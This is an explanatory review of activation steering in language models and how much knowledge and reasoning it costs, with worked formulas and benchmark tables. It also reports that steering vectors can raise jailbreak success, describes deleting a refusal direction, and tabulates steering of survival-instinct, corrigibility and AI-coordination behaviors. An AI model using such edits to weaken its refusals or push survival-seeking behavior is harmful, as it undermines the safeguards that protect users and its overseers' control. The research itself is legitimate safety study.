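# How Much Knowledge and Reasoning Language Models Lose Under Activation Steering

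## What activation steering does to a model and how a loss of ability is measured

Activation steering methods change a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes while it produces text. The model's weights, the parameters set in training, don't change. Researchers have used steering to make chat models more or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with whatever the user has said), more truthful, or more or less likely to refuse a request, and to shift a model's persona or the sentiment of its replies. An edit takes little computing time to set up. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that preparing one took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two. An operator can also adjust the strength of the edit, or remove it, without changing the weights.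 However, an edit aimed at one behavior can disturb others, so a model steered away from sycophancy may also get worse at arithmetic. Researchers disagree about how much ability a model loses this way, partly because they measure the loss differently.

### The residual stream and the steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, which appears in much of the steering research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector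 and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

This additive structure makes steering possible. If a direction in the space of these vectors corresponds to a behavior, adding a vector along that direction at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Steering might also reduce the model's abilities, because the stream carries the facts and intermediate results that the model needs to answer, for example, a physics question, and the later layers receive only the altered sum.

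Much of the evidence on cost concerns one recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues tested on Llama 2 Chat. They began with two-option questions in which one answer shows a behavior and the other shows its opposite. One question on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, proposes changing the model so that it uses more slang, and the two answers are to consent or to decline. They made two copies of each question, ended one with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other with the opposite letter, ran both through the model, and recorded the residual stream at the position of the letter. The two copies differ in a single token, so subtracting one recording from the other cancels most of what they share, such as the topic. Averaging over hundreds of questions then cancels much of what is peculiar to any one of them. For N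 pairs, with a( ) standing for the recorded activations at the chosen layer, the steering vector is

v = (1/N) · Σ [ a(question + matching answer) − a(question + opposite answer) ]

While the model writes its reply, the method adds this vector, times a coefficient c, to the residual stream x at that one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

x′ = x + c · v

A positive coefficient pushes the model toward the behavior and a negative one away from it. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user thinks people should eat only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at a coefficient of 2, the 7B model praised the idea. At −2, it declined to recommend it and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. They chose the layer by testing every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1. The effect was strongest around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the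 13B model.

There are two other kinds of edit. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the stream that lies along it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as x′ = x − (x · r) r for a direction r of length 1. The method has no coefficient to increase, so it gives no control over the behavior beyond deletion, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes. Feature steering uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many rarely active parts called features, and raises or lowers chosen features instead of adding an averaged difference.

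### Relative strength

A coefficient of 1.5 has no fixed meaning. Steering vectors differ in length from one behavior to the next, and the residual stream itself generally grows longer with depth. Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for their seven behaviors to a common length but left the differences between layers alone. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, adds a measure that permits comparison across layers and models, the relative strength:

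relative strength = size of coefficient × length of steering vector ÷ typical length of the residual stream at that layer

The typical length is an average over unsteered runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steering vector has length 4, the stream at the chosen layer has typical length 20, and the coefficient is 1.5. The relative strength, which is the added vector's length divided by the stream's typical length, is then 1.5 × 4 ÷ 20 = 0.3. At a deeper layer where the stream has length 40, the same vector and coefficient give only 0.15, and reaching 0.3 requires a coefficient of 3. Two papers that both report a coefficient of 1.5 may therefore describe interventions of quite different strengths, and readers cannot compare them without knowing the vector and stream lengths.

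Relative strength measures only the size of the push, but its direction also matters. Raj compared CAA vectors with random vectors of the same length, applied with the same coefficient, and the random vectors barely changed the target behavior. Two vectors of equal relative strength may differ in how much they help or harm.

### The benchmarks and two ways of scoring them

Capability loss is the fall in a benchmark score from the unsteered to the steered model. Steering studies mostly draw on a handful of public benchmarks:

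- **MMLU**: four-option exam questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, technology, the humanities and the social sciences.
- **MMLU-Pro**: a harder revision of MMLU, with more options per question.
- **ARC**: multiple-choice science questions, of which ARC-Challenge is the harder part.
- **HellaSwag**: a test of common sense, in which the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of an event.
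- **GSM8K**: school-level word problems in mathematics that take several steps and end in a number.
- **MATH**: 5,000 harder problems in mathematical reasoning.
- **HumanEval**: 164 short Python programming tasks, which a program either passes or fails.
- **TruthfulQA**: questions that invite common human falsehoods, to see how often a model repeats them.

TruthfulQA is used both as a target of steering and as a check for lost abilities. When a study steers for truthfulness, a higher TruthfulQA score is the intended result and is not evidence that the model kept its other abilities.

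Answer-probability scoring grades a multiple-choice question by the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, without having it write an answer. Raj marks each MMLU or ARC-Challenge question correct or incorrect and reports accuracy. For HellaSwag, where the endings differ in length, Raj compares them by average log-probability per token. Panickssery and colleagues recast MMLU as two-option questions and report the average probability of the correct answer. These measures can give different results. If the correct option falls from 90 to 40 percent and the three wrong options rise to 20 percent each, the correct option is still the most probable, so accuracy does not change, but the probability score for that question drops by 50 points.

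Generated-answer scoring grades the answer a model writes out, often after written reasoning. GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval normally work this way. This is closer to how people use a model, and it gives steering more chances to do harm, because the vector is added to the stream at every new token and an early error can carry into later steps. However, a program has to find the final answer in the text, and the score can depend heavily on how it does so. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's fixed GSM8K output, and accuracy went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. Steering that alters a model's style could similarly lower its score without making its arithmetic worse.

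### Percentage points, relative drops and chance

Take a four-option test on which steering lowers a model's score from 65 to 45 percent. The loss is 20 percentage points, or 31 percent of the original score. Both figures flatter the steered model, because anyone guessing at random would get about 25 percent. The unsteered model stood 40 points above that floor and the steered model stands 20 points above it, so half of what the model had beyond guessing has gone. In general,

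share of above-chance score lost = (unsteered score − steered score) ÷ (unsteered score − chance score)

The number of options makes a large difference. The table applies the formula to an invented fall from 65 to 55 percent.

| Test format | Score from guessing | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 10 | 67% |
| Four options | 25% | 10 | 25% |
| Ten options | 10% | 10 | 18% |
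| Written number | about 0% | 10 | 15% |

A small drop on a two-option test, such as the recast MMLU in the first CAA experiments, can therefore mean a serious loss of ability. The starting score also matters. Raj limits capability loss in percentage points. On a four-option test, a limit of 3 points allows a model that scores 65 percent to lose 7.5 percent of its above-chance score, but allows a model that scores 40 percent to lose 20 percent.

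The correction assumes that a model with no ability left would guess at random. This is roughly right under answer-probability scoring, because even a badly damaged model gives some option the highest probability, so its score tends to settle near chance. Under generated-answer scoring, the same model may produce no readable answer and score zero on the same questions. A score below chance is then a sign that the model has stopped answering in the required form, but the score alone can't show whether it has also lost knowledge.

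### Sampling error

A benchmark has a finite number of questions, so a small fall in accuracy may be due to chance. Since the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions, it makes sense to compare their answers question by question and count the flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure for compressed models, which are altered to need less memory or computation, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision. Across six compression schemes, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped, because compression corrected nearly as many answers as it spoiled. They explain that the probability gap between the top two options is usually narrower when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily,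 and some of them change to the right option.

Flips also determine the sampling error. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that when there is no true change in accuracy, the standard error of the measured change is

√( share of answers that flip ÷ number of questions )

With 1,500 questions and 10 percent flips, the standard error is √(0.10 ÷ 1,500), or about 0.8 percentage points. Chance alone would then keep the measured change within about 1.6 points in either direction 95 percent of the time, so a fall of 1 point could easily be chance, while a fall of 3 points is probably real. An analyst who treated the two runs as unrelated, with accuracy near 50 percent, would get a standard error of 1.8 points and could dismiss a real loss as noise. Raj used 1,500 questions each for MMLU and HellaSwag, and acknowledges that a limit of 1 point is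 sensitive to sampling error at that size.

Researchers have to measure the share of flips in each steering study. Singh collected public comparisons of compressed models with their originals and found median shares of 14 percent on MMLU, 7.7 percent on GSM8K and 4.5 percent on HellaSwag, but steering may flip more or fewer answers, depending on its strength. Some flips are unrelated to the intervention, since rounding errors can change a model's output between hardware set-ups or even between batches of requests, as Kübler and colleagues point out. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as the probability of the correct answer, Miller (2024) gives the general rule in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the score differences on each question, divided by the square root of the number of questions.

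Small benchmarks are poor at detecting small losses of ability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that two typical models, each writing one answer to each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to reach the usual threshold of significance. Averaging over many answers per task lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. A lightly steered model resembles its original more than two separate models resemble each other, so a smaller gap may be enough, but a loss of 2 points on a single run of HumanEval would still be hard to distinguish from no loss.

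Steering may reduce a model's ability even when a test finds no significant drop, because a test with too few questions can miss even a large loss. Singh calculates how many questions are needed for an 80 percent chance of establishing that two equally accurate models score within 2 points of each other. At the median flip share for compressed models on MMLU, this takes 2,164 questions, and a 1-point margin takes four times as many.

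Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from measurements like these. Some hold that moderate steering causes almost no loss of ability, others that steering strong enough to change behavior reliably causes a large loss, and others that one should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable and choose the strength accordingly. They disagree about whether the usual benchmarks detect the damage, how the loss grows with strength and varies with model size, which behaviors can be steered with little loss, and whether a well-written prompt would change behavior equally well with less loss.

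## The view that moderate steering costs almost nothing

Some researchers think moderate steering barely reduces a model's knowledge or reasoning because it changes so little. The weights stay the same, so they still hold all the facts and skills learned in training. Averaging over examples to compute the steering vector should remove most of what is unrelated to the target behavior. Adding a small multiple of that vector to the activations should then have little effect on the rest of the computation.

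Geometry partly supports this argument. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, the typical overlap between them (the cosine of the angle, ignoring its sign) is about 1 ÷ √4,096, or 1.6 percent. If a later layer reads an unrelated direction to help recall a date, steering at a relative strength of 0.3 shifts that reading by about 0.3 × 1.6 percent, or 0.5 percent of the stream's length. The rest of the stream already overlaps with that direction by accident, by about 1.6 percent of the stream's length, so the model already functions with about three times as much interference without steering.

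On this view, steering does harm only when the push is large, and proponents accept that large pushes do harm. Panickssery and colleagues tried a wider range of coefficients and found that larger ones made the text worse, as rated by both human readers and GPT-4. They kept to a range that balanced the effect on behavior against the quality of the text. They also suggested that adding the vector at fewer token positions might allow a stronger effect for the same damage to the text. Within their chosen range, they concluded that CAA "minimally reduces capabilities".

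The geometric argument depends on the assumption that the steering vector is unrelated to the directions that carry knowledge, which only measurement can test.

### The first CAA measurements

Panickssery and colleagues tested their claim on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model much weaker than current ones. They drew ten questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 570 in all, and rewrote each to have one right and one wrong option. They then added each of seven steering vectors at layer 14, with a coefficient of 1 or −1, and recorded the average probability the model assigned to the right answer. Without steering, that average was 0.63.

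The table shows those results alongside the effect on behavior. The behavior tests used the same model and coefficients, but at layer 13 and with only 50 questions per behavior. The behavior score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behavior.

| Behavior | MMLU at +1 | MMLU at −1 | Behavior score, unsteered | Behavior score at +1 | Behavior score at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
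| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Hallucination | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Myopic reward | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Survival instinct | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Refusal | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that, with some variation, the intervention "does not significantly affect MMLU performance".

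The results at +1 mostly support this view. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the behavior score by 0.26 and MMLU by 0.01. The survival-instinct vector changed its behavior score by 0.28 and raised MMLU by 0.02. Subtracting the refusal vector also seems harmless, since the refusal score fell by 0.22 while MMLU rose by 0.01. If these were the only results, there would be a strong case that moderate steering does little damage to capabilities.

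At −1, where the vector is subtracted, the MMLU score fell for every behavior except refusal, and the average over all seven was 0.60. The scale makes this loss look smaller than it is.

### Correcting the scores for guessing

Guessing between two options gives 0.50, so the unsteered model's 0.63 is only 0.13 above chance. Panickssery and colleagues don't correct for this, so the percentages below are recalculated from their published scores. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered MMLU to 0.57, which removed 0.06 of the 0.13 margin, or 46 percent. Subtracting the sycophancy vector removed 38 percent. Adding the refusal vector removed 31 percent, as did subtracting the corrigibility or survival instinct vector. Because the published scores have only two decimals, the true figure for hallucination could be anywhere from 40 to 52 percent.

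Subtracting the hallucination vector and subtracting the sycophancy vector produced the two lowest scores of the fourteen, and an operator might well want either edit. Adding the hallucination vector caused no loss, but few people need a model that hallucinates more. The benefits of subtraction were modest. It lowered the hallucination score by 0.12 and the sycophancy score by 0.07. Adding the sycophancy vector also lowered the sycophancy score, by 0.03, so the vector gave little control over sycophancy on these questions.

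Panickssery and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA with the sycophancy vector, using the same model, layer and two-option scoring. Subtracting the vector raised the score from 0.60 to 0.62. As they say, this is a mild effect in the expected direction, but the same edit lowered the MMLU score by 0.05.

Chance is unlikely to explain the largest falls, even with only 570 questions. The paper gives no error bars, but under Miller's rule for average differences, a fall of 0.06 would be within the usual 95 percent range of noise only if the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of at least 0.73. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, over half of the questions would have to swing from near certainty in one letter to near certainty in the other, which a coefficient of 1 is very unlikely to cause.

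A change as small as 0.02 stands out from noise only if the standard deviation is below about 0.24, which is possible but can't be determined from the published figures. The apparent gains at +1 may therefore be noise. Ten questions per subject are also far too few to show whether steering harmed performance in, say, law more than in physics.

Part of the drop may also reflect lower confidence in the same answers rather than lost knowledge. Adding refusal and subtracting hallucination both push a model toward caution, which may make it less likely to choose either letter. The results show that steering had some effect, but Panickssery and colleagues did not report accuracy on the same questions, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

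The MMLU test also used different steering strengths from the paper's sample replies. Those replies, such as the one about desserts, come from the 7B model at coefficients of 2 and −2, so the test doesn't show how much those more visible changes in behavior reduce accuracy.

### A wider test on six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on more models and at a higher coefficient. They were studying whether steering makes models easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests), and they wanted to rule out that their steered models were simply broken. They applied three of their nine steering vectors, for myopic reward, opposition to LGBTQ rights, and self-awareness, with coefficients of 1.5 and −1.5. They measured accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions answered from memory. Each model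 has one unsteered score and six steered scores per benchmark. Figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
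| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

Li and colleagues describe performance as "virtually unchanged", with the largest change in each model typically below 5 percent. Some results in their table support this. Steering barely changed the 3B Qwen model's MMLU score and lowered the 32B model's by about 1.5 points.

However, several of the unchanged scores are hard to accept as evidence. Each of the four Qwen models has the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, in all seven conditions. Even harmless edits usually change a few answers, and some of the same vectors changed the 7B Qwen model's MMLU score by 12 points. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so running the unsteered model seven times would give the same result. The most likely explanation is that the steering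 was not applied to the models in that test.

Gemma's MMLU score is suspicious for a different reason. It is 22.0 in every condition, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model that answered nearly every question with the same letter would score about this much, and so might a capable model whose answers the grading program could not read. In either case, steering could reduce the model's knowledge with almost no effect on the score.

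These constant scores occur in five of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In two of the other seven, the largest change exceeds 5 points, so the claim of "typically below 5 percent" depends partly on tests that probably couldn't have detected a change.

The clearest loss is in Llama 2 7B, the only model in this group from the family that Panickssery and colleagues used. All six edits lowered its MMLU score, by 6 points on average and 8.5 at worst. The largest drop removed about a quarter of the model's above-chance score. All six also lowered its TriviaQA score, by up to 3.7 points. Adding a myopic-reward vector, which both papers tested, raised the 13B model's score by 0.02 in the first CAA test but lowered the 7B model's score by 5 points here. The two tests differ in steering strength, model size, number of answer options and scoring, so the results don't conflict, but the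 earlier one can't be generalized to all steering.

A 5-point loss is small compared with the collapse that very strong steering can cause. But the unsteered 32B Qwen model scores only 4.5 points higher on MMLU than the 14B one, so a 5-point loss on the larger model would cancel the whole benefit of having more than twice as many parameters. This probably matters for a chatbot that answers medical questions, though it may not for one that suggests recipes.

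The main experiments by Li and colleagues also bear on the geometric argument. They compared their steering vectors with the direction that controls refusal in each model. Many of the vectors overlapped with that direction well beyond chance, even though they came from other behaviors. Steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. For one type of attack, the overlap accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in this effect in five of the six models. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each vector, the effect shrank by only roughly 15 to 25 percent in those five models, so most of it came from something else.

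A steering vector can therefore contain parts of other behaviors besides the one it targets, even when the model's score on a knowledge test barely changes. The calculation with unrelated directions estimates the side effects of a vector that contains only the target behavior, and real vectors can do more harm than that.

### When steering raises a score

Steering can also improve a model's benchmark results. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. The small model tends to repeat the same lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra edited 0.016 percent of the small model's weights, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

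Astra changed weights, so this is not activation steering in the strict sense. But Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that the edit is equivalent to a form of it. With u for a fixed direction and h for the current activations inside the edited layer, the edit amounts to

x′ = x + s(h) · u

CAA uses the same coefficient at every token, whereas here the strength s(h) rises and falls with the activations.

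Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra found the direction. Using a method close to CAA, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it, and took the difference between their average residual streams. It then edited two layers to reverse their contribution along this loop direction and multiply it by five. On practice problems, deleting the loop component from the two layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 percent, and the final edit reached 55 percent. An edit along a random direction reached only 12.5 percent, so the gain depended on finding the right direction.

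Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, obtained a similar improvement without changing the model's weights. Syed first trained a small set of weights to stop the loops, then found that the trained edit was nearly the same as adding a constant vector in each of the first three layers. Adding those three vectors to the original model raised accuracy on 96 MATH-500 problems from 11.5 to 45.8 percent, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The number of problems on which the model finished its reasoning rose from one to 57.

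These gains do not refute the idea that steering must reduce ability, because the model had not become much better at mathematics. When Syed switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, the unedited model scored 41.0 percent on MATH-500. It could already solve many of the problems, as long as it did not start looping. In Syed's reproduction, Astra's edit scored 52.1 percent with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, but only 6.7 percent with a limit of 4,096.

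A comparison with another small model supports the same conclusion. Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, and *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that Astra could raise that model's score from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent. Maier also points out that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each computing budget, so nobody knows how often it would find an edit this good.

Steering may remove an obstacle and do damage at the same time, so gains like this make small changes in a benchmark score harder to interpret. With thinking mode off, where loops were not the problem, Astra's edit lowered the Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 41.0 to 37.2 percent. The drop could be chance (p = 0.07), and the edited model scored slightly higher on GSM8K and HumanEval in the same mode. But if the loss is real, a researcher who tested only thinking mode would have seen a gain of 40 points and missed the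 damage.

Something similar may have happened in the 7B Qwen model that Li and colleagues steered. Its unsteered MMLU score was 20 points below that of the 3B model in the same family, which suggests that the test failed to register many of its answers. One of the self-awareness edits raised its score by 12.3 points. That edit may have made the answers easier to grade, and any knowledge the model lost would not show in the total.

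## The view that steering strong enough to work is expensive

Other researchers think steering seems to do little harm to accuracy mainly because the tests use weak steering, narrow benchmarks, or both. They expect steering strong enough to change what a model writes to also make its answers noticeably less accurate. The first CAA tests are open to this criticism, since Panickssery and colleagues ran MMLU only at strengths that barely changed some behaviors, such as sycophancy.

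A benchmark can also test a model with almost no steering applied. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) added a steering vector only at the last token position. When a model writes out an answer, each new token becomes the last one, so the steering continues throughout the reply. Under answer-probability scoring, the model reads the question once and is steered only once. MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried, but fell from 80 to 36 percent when they steered all token positions. They therefore made GSM8K, which the model answers in writing, their main test of ability.

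### The call to report losses

Braun and colleagues report in the blog post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that steering vectors tended to lower performance in their experiments, often by a lot. They say many steering papers either don't measure this loss or measure it in ways that make it look smaller. They cite work by Cooper Stickland and colleagues on MT-Bench, a set of complex questions that models answer in writing. In some cases, steering made the answers worse by about as much as halving the computation used for pretraining would.

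Braun and colleagues ask researchers to test steered models on small versions of popular benchmarks and to report the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on high-quality writing. They expect some rise in perplexity. For example, a model steered away from toxic language should get worse at predicting toxic text.

They also think papers exaggerate how well steering works. They report that Tan and colleagues found many behaviors that CAA could not steer at any layer or strength, and that Pres and colleagues found CAA less effective than earlier papers reported. A small loss in knowledge or reasoning means little if the vector hardly affects the behavior, so a fair test has to measure both, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does.

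### Auto Steer on 171 exam questions

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, did this for Auto Steer, a feature steering tool from the company Goodfire. The user types a request such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates examples that do and do not fit the request, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and optimizes a value for each feature. It returns a short list of features and values, so the user never has to choose a strength.

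Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains how the company's tools apply this kind of edit. The autoencoder approximates the residual stream x as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by an activation hᵢ, plus a constant. Changing the activations to new values h̃ᵢ, and leaving alone whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, gives

x′ = x + Σ (h̃ᵢ − hᵢ) · dᵢ

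Like CAA, this method adds a vector to the stream, but the vector combines several features. Its length can vary from token to token because it depends on how active those features already were. Goodfire's autoencoders work at layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model.

Sprejer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with 14 requested styles. Ten were innocuous, such as funny, concise or empathetic. The researchers considered the other four (persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading) relevant to safety. They asked the models three questions from each MMLU subject, 171 in all, and required them to reason in writing before answering.

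Each model answered every question under four conditions for each style: no intervention (the control), a request for the style in the prompt, Auto Steer with the prompt unchanged, and Auto Steer plus the request. This produced 9,576 replies per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it fitted the requested style, using criteria it had written for each style beforehand.

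| Model | Condition | Behavior (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
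| Llama 70B | Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The paper's summary reports that accuracy fell from 66 to 46 percent and from 87 to 73 percent, but it uses the prompted models as the baseline. Compared with the untouched control, accuracy fell from 64.1 to 46.3 percent on the 8B model and from 85.5 to 73.4 percent on the 70B model. These losses of 17.8 and 12.1 points are still far larger than any in the first CAA test. The 8B model's coherence also fell by half.

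Auto Steer raised the average behavior score by only about half a point on each model. Most replies scored either 1 or 5 for behavior, so the method tended to either succeed completely or have no effect.

A stronger change in behavior does not always mean a greater loss of accuracy, because the loss also depends on how the change is produced. In the combined condition, which adds the request to the prompt while using Auto Steer, the 8B model's behavior changed more than with Auto Steer alone, and the model recovered 6.6 points of accuracy. The 70B model recovered 5.6 points, but its behavior changed less than with Auto Steer alone.

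### Losses by style

Accuracy under Auto Steer varied greatly between styles. On the 8B model it was 61.4 percent for persuasive and 60.8 percent for both concise and diplomatic, close to the control, but 33.3 percent for emotional, 32.2 percent for humorous and 24.7 percent for educational, which is about what random guessing would give. Coherence for those three styles was between 1.4 and 1.8, where a score of 2 means a reader can pick out some relevant ideas but no clear structure.

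This pattern is the best evidence in the paper that visibly changing a model's style reduces its knowledge and reasoning. Some of the styles already suit exam questions. Unsteered replies scored 4.9 for professional and at least 4.0 for diplomatic, so Auto Steer had little to change. Scores for humorous and emotional started near 1 and typically rose to between 4 and 5, and these styles had some of the largest losses.

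An alternative explanation is that jokes and sympathy interfere with answering exam questions, whatever method produces them. Sprejer and colleagues reject this because prompts for the same styles did not lower accuracy overall. However, the prompts barely changed behavior, raising the average score by 0.20 on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B model, which may be partly why they preserved accuracy. A fairer test would compare steering and prompting when both produce equally humorous replies.

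The larger model usually lost less accuracy, though sometimes the difference was small. With the educational style, the 70B model scored 62.0 percent and the 8B model scored 24.7 percent. With the motivational style, the 70B model's accuracy fell to 36.3 percent, a loss of about 49 points. That style accounts for about 3.5 points of the model's 12.1-point average loss.

Sprejer and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and accuracy on both models. Replies with coherence near 1 were right 30 to 35 percent of the time, and those with coherence of 5 were right 70 to 90 percent of the time. They conclude that steering disrupts the reasoning as well as the surface of the text. The correlation gives only weak support for this, because it explains about 9 percent of the variation in accuracy, and a hard question can produce both muddled reasoning and a wrong answer without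 any steering.

### How much of the loss is lost knowledge?

Another problem is that the accuracy figures mix wrong answers with missing ones. Sprejer and colleagues required each reply to mark its final answer with a tag, and they counted every reply without a valid tag as wrong. They defend this by saying that the replies without tags were mostly incoherent too. The scoring is reasonable if the aim is to measure how useful the steered model is, because an unreadable answer doesn't help the user.

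The paper doesn't report how many replies lacked the tag, but we can calculate how many would explain the whole loss. Suppose the control always used the tag, and the steered model was as accurate as the control whenever it used one. The 8B model would then score 46.3 percent if it left out the tag in 28 percent of replies. For the 70B model, missing tags in 14 percent of replies would explain the loss. The 28 percent figure is plausible, given an average coherence of 2.24. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from questions the model could still answer but didn't answer in the required form.

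Grading errors can be common even in careful work. After finding that their grading program could not parse some correct answers, Bhandari and Wade audited their GSM8K scores and changed 1,644 grades. Under the original grades, one of their Llama runs appeared to lose too much accuracy to include in the analysis.

The small number of questions is a less serious objection. The 14 styles reuse the same 171 questions, so the thousands of replies are not independent. But the formula from Kübler and colleagues gives a worst-case error. The accuracy figures imply that at most 90 percent of the 8B model's answers and 41 percent of the 70B model's flipped, so the standard errors are at most 7.2 and 4.9 points. Each loss is about 2.5 times its worst-case standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain either. For a single style, the sample is large enough to establish a 30-point fall, but not to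 show whether steering toward concise replies lowered accuracy by 3 points or not at all.

### One tool at one strength

The main limitation is that Sprejer and colleagues tested only the strengths that Auto Steer chose. They point out that a typical user would have received these settings. They also acknowledge that a weaker setting might have changed behavior with less damage, and that the default strengths might explain why the two models lost different amounts.

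An earlier example from Goodfire's own researchers supports this worry. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024), they steered the model toward talking like a pirate and gradually raised the strength on Goodfire's scale. A few pirate expressions appeared at 0.4, and the style changed fully at around 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and the model had converted quantities to nautical units such as knots.

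In this example, an operator could get the full change in style and keep most of the facts, but only within a narrow range of steering strengths. If Auto Steer often set the strength above that range, the losses in *Mind the Performance Gap* reflect Auto Steer's calibration more than steering in general. The example is only an illustration, though, and doesn't show whether styles such as humor have a similar range.

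The problem may also lie in the choice of features. Sprejer had run a smaller pilot in January 2025, described in *Mind the Coherence Gap*. In one condition, Llama 3.3 70B received the ten features most relevant to a request, picked three and set their strengths. On the 70B model, this mostly beat Auto Steer on both behavior and coherence. A default setting could also fail badly. When asked for a story about a magical forest and steered to be creative, the model produced text beginning "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark".

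Goodfire has since retired the service. Its autoencoder demo and API are deprecated, according to a notice from February 2026. The autoencoders themselves are public, but anyone testing Auto Steer at other strengths would probably have to rebuild the part that selects features.

Feature steering has also caused losses outside Goodfire's tool. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified features linked to refusal to make a model resist jailbreaks. This worked, but the model's scores fell on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal.

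### Four kinds of steering vector compared

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, provide a broader check. They compared CAA with three other ways of finding a steering vector from the same kind of contrasting examples:

- **PCA** takes the direction along which the differences in activations vary most.
- **TopPC** is a variant of PCA that uses deeper layers.
- **ITI** trains a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of activations and steers at right angles to its boundary.

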